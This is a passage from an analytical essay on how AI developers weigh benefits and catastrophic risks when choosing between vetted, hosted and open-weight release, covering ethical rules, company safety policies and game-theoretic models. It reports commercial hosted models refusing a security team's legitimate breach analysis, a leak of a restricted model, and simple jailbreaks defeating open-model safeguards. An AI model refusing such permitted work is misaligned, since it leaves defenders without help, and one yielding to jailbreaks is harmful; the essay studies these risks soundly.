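Prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named, is the view that a given benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The units in the example already account for the fact that a poor person gains more wellbeing from an extra dollar than a rich person does. A prioritarian also gives extra weight to the poor person's wellbeing itself, but sees no value in making rich people worse off just to make people equal.

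Suppose the developer counts the poorer half three times as much as the richer half. The result depends on whether it applies this weight to their losses too:

| Method | Vetted access | Public hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 9 | 24 | 18 |
| Triple the poorer half's benefits only | 11 | 44 | 50 |
| Triple the poorer half's benefits and losses | 9 | 38 | 30 |

Open weights come out ahead only if the developer triples the poorer half's benefits without also tripling its losses. Supporters of wider access can easily make this mistake, because access clearly helps particular people while a catastrophe seems to be everybody's problem. But if poor people's gains count for more, their deaths should too. When gains and losses are multiplied equally, public hosted access beats open weights however much priority the poorer half gets, because it leaves that half with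 a net gain of 7 units instead of 6.

That result assumes that a catastrophe would harm both halves equally. An attack on computer networks might take 1,500 units from the richer half and only 500 from the poorer half. Public hosted access would then win at triple weight, by 41 to 40, and open weights would win at quadruple weight. If a disease did the reverse, even vetted access would leave the poorer half worse off than no release. A developer that wants to give priority to the worse off therefore needs to know who would suffer in a catastrophe as well as who would use the model.

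No calculation can show that the right weight is three rather than two or ten. A fixed weight is also a simplification, because a catastrophe would make many rich people badly off too. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives turn out would also give extra weight to these rich people's losses, which makes the rule more cautious.

### Offering terms that everyone could accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism forbids acts that violate any set of principles nobody could reasonably reject. A developer applying this view to a release decision would consider each person's complaint separately instead of adding everyone's gains together, so a small convenience for billions of people could not outweigh one person's death.

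In the example, the expected gains after subtracting each half's share of the risk are:

| Option | Richer half | Poorer half |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 9 | 0 |
| Public hosted access | 17 | 7 |
| Open weights | 12 | 6 |

Both halves do best under public hosted access, so neither has an obvious reason to reject it. Economists would call the other options Pareto inferior, because a different choice would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Bostrom and colleagues include avoiding this kind of waste among their aims for AI policy.

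But these figures are averages for each half of the population, and some people will do worse than the average. Suppose half of the people in the poorer half get no benefit from the model. They would still bear an expected loss of 1.5 units, so they could reasonably reject the release. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, they would have a claim to at least 1.5 units in return. The richer half could provide this out of its 17 units and still gain far more than under any other option.

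Whether the terms are acceptable also depends on whether people judge them before or after the outcome is known. Before the release, each person faces a small risk and might accept it for a decent benefit. After a catastrophe, a victim has lost everything, and no survivor has gained nearly as much. A rule that judged activities by the worst complaint anyone could have afterwards would forbid almost all risky ones, including flying aeroplanes over houses.

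Judging risks beforehand is more practical, but it treats extinction too much like an ordinary risk of death. For each person alive, a 0.3% chance that everyone dies is the same personal risk as a disease certain to kill three people in every thousand at random. But only the first could end humanity, and the future people who would then never exist cannot object. Contractualism therefore works well for protecting individuals from unfair terms, but it should be combined with another rule, such as a ceiling on extinction risk, when everyone might die together.

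In the example, a ceiling from 0.3% to just below 1% would also lead to public hosted access, assuming the developer cares about how the poorer half fares. All four rules would then agree, unless the developer gives enormous weight to future people. Other numbers would produce more conflict. A developer does need to decide how much catastrophic risk is too much, but the example suggests that it may not need to settle the whole philosophical dispute.

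### How companies set thresholds

AI companies' policies most resemble a ceiling, but they usually define it by a model's capabilities rather than the probability of a catastrophe. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes commitments to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind introduced its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in 2024.

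OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

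In September 2026 OpenAI concluded for the first time that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for release, so even its highest threshold does not limit how dangerous a model's abilities may be. The limit is supposed to apply to the risk that remains after the safeguards, but the phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

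OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, researchers must contain the model in isolated computing environments. Before employees use it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely. Public release requires protection against misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model on a large scale.

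OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could better inform a release decision, but whoever judges it would still need to know what level of risk to accept.

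Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely
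- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in areas such as weapons, energy and AI itself

Anthropic sets a fairly precise threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also crosses it, if the doubling is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

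A threshold's wording can change which models count as dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons applied to damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the bar for ability is arguably higher, because the model must now substitute for a world-leading specialist rather than just give significant help.

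Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For weapons, this means arguing that the model will not make users, or people who steal it, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so a developer could not use this standard to choose between the 0.1% and 0.3% options in the example.

### When competitors don't follow the rule

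*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company dropped its promise to meet its full safety standard regardless of what its competitors did.

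Anthropic's reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

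Anthropic's argument is a reasonable forecast of what might happen, but it badly weakens a ceiling on risk, which is most useful when competition makes it hard to obey. Every company can point to the others and call its own contribution small, and the total risk can then rise without any of them thinking it has done something unacceptable.

Anthropic keeps some protections against this. When an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive. Anthropic also promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its relevant competitors have strong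 safeguards.

Anthropic also says it may pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This shows that a company can hold back without a fixed ceiling, but outsiders cannot easily predict when it will pause or what would justify ending the pause.

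### Whether companies count benefits and who gets them

OpenAI promises to minimise risks sufficiently before deployment, which is a test that considers only risk. Anthropic also requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so its approach is closer to weighing gains against losses.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it considered came mostly from remaining a leading AI company, which meant it could develop safety methods that others might copy, advise governments with more authority, and put extra effort into uses such as medicine and education. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

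These benefits are real, but Anthropic did not add them up or compare them with an estimate of the total expected harm. It reasoned that the benefits were enough because the risks were low, while admitting that its work might also speed up less careful competitors, an effect it found hard to analyse. The test also covered the company's activities as a whole, so a developer could pass it and still choose a bad form of release for a particular model. A developer cannot tell from the benefits of staying in business whether vetted access is better than public hosted access.

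The risk ratings are in words too. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The rating covered hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. The change shows the direction of the risk but not its size. Two reviewers could agree that a risk is "low" while one means 1% and the other 0.01%.

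Anthropic does not require its risk reports to consider how the benefits are distributed. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) separately sets a goal that AI's benefits "are shared by everyone", but that goal does not affect a release decision unless somebody has to apply it there. Under the scaling policy, a model that gave 10 units of benefit to the richer half of the population and 1 to the poorer half would look just as good as one that did the opposite.

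### The lack of agreed criteria for acceptable risk

In most established forms of risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it measures the risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, compares the result with the limit it set, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. The order matters because an organisation that sets the limit after seeing the results may choose whatever limit allows the product to go ahead.

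*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds unresolved problems throughout this process for the most capable AI models, including how to set criteria, determine which risks are acceptable and decide on deployment. Most existing AI standards date from before general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow purpose. The science also changes too quickly for a stable consensus, and some of the companies' new safety practices may undermine established methods. Ziosi and colleagues list the problems and say who might solve them, but deliberately propose no solutions.

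The definition of risk affects how a developer balances safety and benefits. Ziosi and colleagues describe two definitions from international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the harm-based definition because it suits decisions in which lives are at stake. But a developer that uses it needs to assess benefits separately, or its assessment will leave out the people who lose access to the model.

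Uncertainty about the harms makes it harder to apply any criterion. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer that has not thought of an attack cannot include it when calculating expected loss or compare it with a ceiling.

Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument instead, but acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as one. Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge all the leading developers' arguments.

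A company can publish the range of risk it would accept, its current estimates and the weight it gives to people who are worse off, even though uncertainty is a good reason not to fix every test years ahead. The numbers would be rough and critics would attack them, but those critics could see whether they disagreed with the company about the facts or about what is fair. The company would also find it harder to change its standard quietly when it had a valuable model to sell.

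## Estimating who gains and who is delayed

To apply any of these rules, a developer has to estimate what each form of release would change, and for whom. Withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute for it, and they may be hospital technicians and volunteer programmers rather than spies. Commey built a mathematical model to work out whom withholding delays and when the benefits of the delay outweigh its harms.

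### Three groups and four policies

Commey starts with a developer that has already trained a dual-use model, which three groups might use:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they cannot get the model itself.
- Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and mostly attack when a tool is cheap and easy to use.
- Dispersed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect their own software, often with few resources.

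The developer chooses among four policies. Controlled access means hosted or vetted access. Under a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders the model at once and publishes the weights later, with safeguards. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, one with safeguards and one with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but that safeguards still deter many opportunistic attackers.

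Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Each group finds one at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long it has already waited. The rates of independent routes add up, so a group with a rate of 0.5 for stealing the weights and 0.45 for getting a rival's model has a total rate of 0.95.

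Commey then scores each policy:

welfare = benefits − harm − irreversible loss

The benefits include privacy, competition and local control of the technology. Harm comes partly from opportunistic misuse and partly from the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do. A large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Later benefits and harms count for less, so a harm one year away has about 70% of the weight of the same harm today. Irreversibility adds a one-time expected loss, mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

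This is a version of the expected-value rule. It gives no priority to the worse off, but Commey calculates the effects on each group before adding them up, so a developer can at least see which groups a policy delays.

### What a release adds for each group

Suppose a model is worth q units of capability to a group. After t years of restriction, the chance that the group still has no substitute is exp(−λt), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A release would have given the group the model for certain. The expected capability that the release adds by time t is therefore:

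added capability = q × exp(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. These are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute. After one year, they give:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Capability added by release, per unit of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
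| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Dispersed defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | Very long | About 0% | About 1.00 |

Restriction can therefore widen inequality without stopping the strongest attackers. A state agency that can steal a model or train its own may have the capability within a year, while a small hospital is still waiting for it. In the baseline, the difference is only 11 percentage points after a year, but it would be larger if attackers had many more routes to the capability than defenders.

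Opportunistic attackers gain the most from a release because restriction works best against them. Keeping a model from amateur criminals is a much better reason to withhold it than keeping it from a foreign intelligence service.

The same model may also be more useful to some groups than to others. At baseline, Commey values it at 1.10 units for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, release adds 0.43 units for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Before about seven months, however, attackers gain more, because the model is more useful to them and few have found a substitute yet. Which group gains more can therefore depend on the date a developer picks for the comparison.

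### When the argument for release fails

Commey gives several counterexamples to the idea that openness always helps the weaker side. If defenders have a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers only 0.2, release adds 0.82 units to attackers after a year, nearly four times the 0.22 it adds to defenders. This might happen if large software companies could easily get rival models while a criminal group could not.

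Attackers may gain more from a release than defenders do, even if attackers find substitutes faster. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at a rate of 0.5, release favours the defenders when the model is equally useful to both. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, attackers gain 0.68 units from release and defenders gain 0.61.

Safeguards on open weights are worth having if they prevent enough opportunistic misuse to make up for the legitimate work they obstruct. In Commey's baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. A filter that amateurs could remove in five minutes but that still blocked ordinary security work would be much worse.

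To find out how much attackers' speed matters, Commey also uses a simplified version in which harm rises in direct proportion to capability. The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the better open release looks compared with controlled access, so the better policy changes at most once, from controlled access to open release. It may never change, because controlled access can be better at every speed if opportunistic misuse is severe, and open release can be if everyday benefits are large.

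If a state adversary already has an adequate substitute for a model, restricting the model does not reduce that adversary's capability, but it may take a useful tool away from defenders. The restriction can still be justified if it prevents enough misuse by other people or a large enough irreversible loss.

### Whether a head start is long enough

A defender-first window gives defenders the model before attackers have it. It protects people only if defenders find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get a substitute or the developer publishes the weights.

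Let μ (mu) be the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, so that they take 1/μ years on average. If the window lasts τ (tau) years, their chance of deploying in time is:

chance of success = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

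In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. An endless window would raise that only to 72%. If defenders instead take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. A longer window would barely help, because attackers would usually have their substitute before defenders finished.

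Attackers may well be faster than the baseline assumes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. If sophisticated attackers needed six months on average, the chance of success for a one-year window would fall from 70% to 55%. The lag is only a rough estimate of the time attackers need, since they could steal a model sooner or take months to learn to use a new one. A published rival model would also reach attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently.

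Commey's window also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's restricted model on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but another group might have. A developer could treat leaks as another route for attackers and add them to λ. The rate would probably rise with the number of recipients, so including more defenders could make the window fairer but less secure.

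Anthropic's figures give some evidence of how quickly defenders can act. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12% of the flaws. Some of the reports were recent, so the final share should be higher. But a patch protects only the people who install it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its early-access programme for defenders, also says that some volunteer maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. The deployment rate therefore depends on how much help maintainers get as well as on who gets the model.

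### How the four policies compare

In Commey's baseline, the defender-first window narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. The units have no natural meaning, and all the totals are negative because attackers would do some harm even if nobody had the model, so only the differences between policies matter. Commey's formulas and baseline values give these components:

| Policy | Benefits | Harm | Irreversible loss | Cost of delay | Welfare |
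|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.07 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.96 |

In Commey's model, safeguarded open weights and controlled access cause almost the same harm, because open weights allow more opportunistic misuse but also help many more defenders. Open weights score higher overall because Commey assumes they bring over four times the everyday benefits of controlled access. If both policies brought the same benefits, controlled access would score about 0.40 units higher. Commey acknowledges that the order of benefits is the model's most consequential structural assumption.

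A supporter of open weights therefore needs evidence about benefits as well as attackers. In this baseline, open weights are not necessarily better even when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders.

The 1.72-year window is not a recommendation either. Commey only allowed windows of up to two years, and the best one is close to that limit. Whether the window is better than immediate release also depends on how quickly defenders put the published model to use. It remains better if they take longer than sophisticated attackers, but immediate release could be better if they are faster.

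To see how much the ranking depends on the baseline, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of attackers, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the size of the benefits. The shares of combinations in which each policy won were:

| Policy | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

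Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, without any evidence that each combination was equally likely. The 43.6% figure therefore depends on those choices and is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the best policy.

When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time. With wider ranges, it won 32.3% of the time, almost as often as safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. In the original set, 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01 units.

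Controlled access won in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter where attackers found substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest, and from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access rose. So a developer deciding what to measure first should examine opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access at least as carefully as foreign rivals.

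### Adding existential risk

A developer can count existential risk as part of the irreversible loss in the calculation. If publishing weights adds a small chance of extinction, the developer multiplies that chance by the value it puts on humanity's survival and adds the result to the loss.

At baseline, safeguarded open weights score 0.347 units higher than controlled access. The benefits of safeguarded open weights total about one unit. If their irreversible loss rises from 0.38 to above 0.727 units, controlled access scores higher. If extinction counts as a loss of a million units, an added extinction risk of one in 2.9 million would be enough to reverse the ranking. For people who place an enormous value on future generations, a far smaller added risk would be enough, so the choice again depends on a probability that nobody can estimate.

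With the defender-first window limited to two years, controlled access becomes the best policy overall only when the irreversible loss has risen by about 0.79 units. A smaller rise is not enough because the defender-first window delays the loss until the weights are published at its end. Commey discounts that loss at the same rate as everything else, so after two years it counts only about half as much.

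That discount is hard to defend for extinction. A company might reasonably care less about profits in two years than about profits today, but extinction in 2028 would not be half as bad as extinction in 2026. A delay has some value if people can use the time to make the release safer, because that reduces the probability of disaster. But Commey's formula also rewards postponing the same disaster, which is much less valuable.

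Controlled access may also cause irreversible losses, for example if a government takes over the provider or an attacker compromises it. Commey sets this loss at zero in the baseline, which favours controlled access. A developer that worries about permanent concentration of power would set it higher. Adding the same amount to the irreversible losses of controlled access and safeguarded open weights would not change how the two rank against each other.

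### A game between attackers and defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the defender-first window in more detail, using a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. A developer moves first by deciding how long to withhold a new model from attackers. The developer can publish the model at once, give defenders a head start or withhold it from both sides.

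A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds, and each player may attempt one step per round. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. It takes about nine more weeks for everyone to install the patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program to exploit it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch.

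Each step has a chance of success that depends on which model the player has. If the chance is 25% a round, the step takes four rounds on average. For a single flaw, the estimates that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and its stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, imply these average times if the attacker does not copy a patch:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker can exploit the flaw | Defender ships a patch |
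|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the better model to both sides speeds up both but doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has it, the defender leads by 1.5 weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share.

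In the full game, they first gave both sides the same model, testing five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but their estimates for GPT-4o imply that the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, four or five weeks before the attacker was ready. The attacker moves ahead with later models because its estimated chances of success improve faster. If future models were especially good at writing and testing patches, giving them to both sides might help the defender. Landolt and colleagues found that these two defensive skills had the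 most influence on whether attacks succeeded.

With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate publication, it improved welfare by 3.48 units and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best head start was 12 rounds. Because the result doubles when a second flaw is added, a developer cannot use it to decide how many weeks to wait, and Landolt and colleagues say that their model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

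They also had no public data on how much delaying a release costs a developer, so they looked for a range of costs in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum, and chose a value from it. With their estimates for Mythos Preview, a head start remained best at the other costs they examined, but its length depended on the cost.

Landolt and colleagues treat all defenders as one player, so in their model a head start reaches everyone who needs protection. This leaves out much of the fairness problem, because a developer might choose large technology companies and exclude a small hospital that runs different software. Commey's baseline assumes that the selected group provides 48% of the defensive reach of a public release. Under that assumption, a head start that appears to benefit defenders as a whole can leave about half of that reach missing until the weights are released.

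Both models are about misuse, mainly in cybersecurity, and neither represents loss of control. Attackers and defenders use AI as a tool, and the AI system never acts against both of them or against its developer. A developer could add an estimate of the danger from loss of control to the irreversible losses in Commey's model, but the model would not help make that estimate. The results may not carry over to biological weapons either, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

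### Estimates from language models

Landolt and colleagues used five instances of GPT-5.1 to estimate the chances of success in their game. They gave the instances different roles, such as threat analyst and malware specialist, along with the results of cybersecurity and programming tests. Each instance estimated how likely an AI model was to complete one step in a week.

The method is an automated form of the Delphi process, in which experts make independent estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested it on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

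Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which human experts had estimated how much AI would help people develop malware. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one of two human panels' by 5 percentage points on average, while the panels differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the true answers, so the experts and the model could share the same mistakes.

The method is less reliable at showing how uncertain its answers are. The panellists' stated ranges contained the true test score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Five experts that all run on GPT-5.1 are also more like one expert than five independent ones. In another comparison, different roles played by the same model disagreed by 2.4 percentage points at first and 0.5 after they had read the summary, while different models playing the same role still disagreed by 4.4 points.

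This weakens the game's best-known result. Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of estimates for each of four model upgrades and found that a head start was best in 80% to 95% of them. But they based the amount of random variation on how much the GPT-5.1 panel disagreed. Lorenz and Fritz, who also co-wrote the game, warn that disagreement within a panel does not capture all the uncertainty. They recommend looking at the first round of answers and comparing different models. A developer could do both cheaply, and could also replace some estimates with records of how long defenders take to find, patch and install fixes.

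## Choosing between open weights and hosted access

A developer most needs good estimates when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because it cannot take the weights back if it was wrong. Supporters of publishing argue that hosted services leave out people who need AI, but open weights are fairer only if those people can run the model. Opponents argue that attackers would benefit too, but withholding the weights is safer only if attackers cannot soon download a model that is just as good.

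### Who benefits from open weights

Hosted services are a poor choice for anyone who cannot safely share data with the provider. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her questions go to a company, and a government might demand them or a spy might steal them. If she runs a model on her own computer, her questions stay there. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

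A provider can also change or retire a hosted model, or a government can cut off access to it, but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) reports that governments and companies around the world were unnerved when the US government suspended access to Mythos.

Local control can matter a great deal in an emergency. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which also kept the evidence private. But Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, and few other victims would have been as well prepared.

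Open weights also let people adapt models to languages that companies neglect. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* reports that leading models work well in only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open source and has reason to choose favourable examples, but the benefits are real. They don't require the most powerful models, so a developer could support such projects without publishing its most dangerous model.

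Open models are also often cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack. At advertised prices, the attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models.

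The cheapest model also didn't get as far in the attack, and these prices leave out staff and equipment. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla, but the whole bill would still be under $6 even if all of it rose 4.6-fold. Attackers save as much from these low prices as defenders do.

### Whether the people left out can run the models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would require 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A small hospital is free to download the model, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 processors, far more than such a hospital could provide.

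Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss fits on one 80-gigabyte processor, and DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside its R1 model in January 2025. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored 3 points below the best closed model on a general capability index. The best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single processor scored 23 points below it. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists need.

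The hospital could instead pay a company to run Kimi K3 for it. Many users of open models seem to do this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

The hospital gives up some of the benefits of open weights under this arrangement, because it has to pay another company and trust it with its data. But it can move to a different host if the first raises its prices or drops the model. Moonshot still has some influence over the choice of hosts, because its licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed. An organisation that runs the model internally does not need such an agreement.

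Data on who uses open models mostly describe developers. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Closed models were ahead only in Western Europe and South America. However, developers' projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and the obstacles were not the same everywhere:

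| Answer | North America | South Asia | South America |
|---|---|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 27% | 39% | 28% |
| Lack of specialised support | 16% | 31% | 23% |
| No major challenges | 21% | 5% | 4% |

Developers in all three regions complained about computing costs at similar rates, but those in South Asia were almost twice as likely as those in North America to lack specialised support. Mozilla's regional figures have no separate column for Africa, where people probably use AI least. They also don't show how many hospitals, schools or activists run open models, or who adapts them to neglected languages.

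Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Open weights could easily have the same result. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) similarly argues that countries do not gain knowledge, control or capability from access alone.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim about fairness than advocates often make. Publishing weights helps people directly if they have hardware and technical skills, and helps others indirectly if somebody builds a service for them or trains a smaller model.

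### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used or recall it, and cannot test everything that people will make from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that users can retrain a model, combine it with others or connect it to tools, so safety-testing the original reveals little about the versions people will use.

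The safeguards on recent open models have been weak even before anyone altered them. In a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.AI's next model between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

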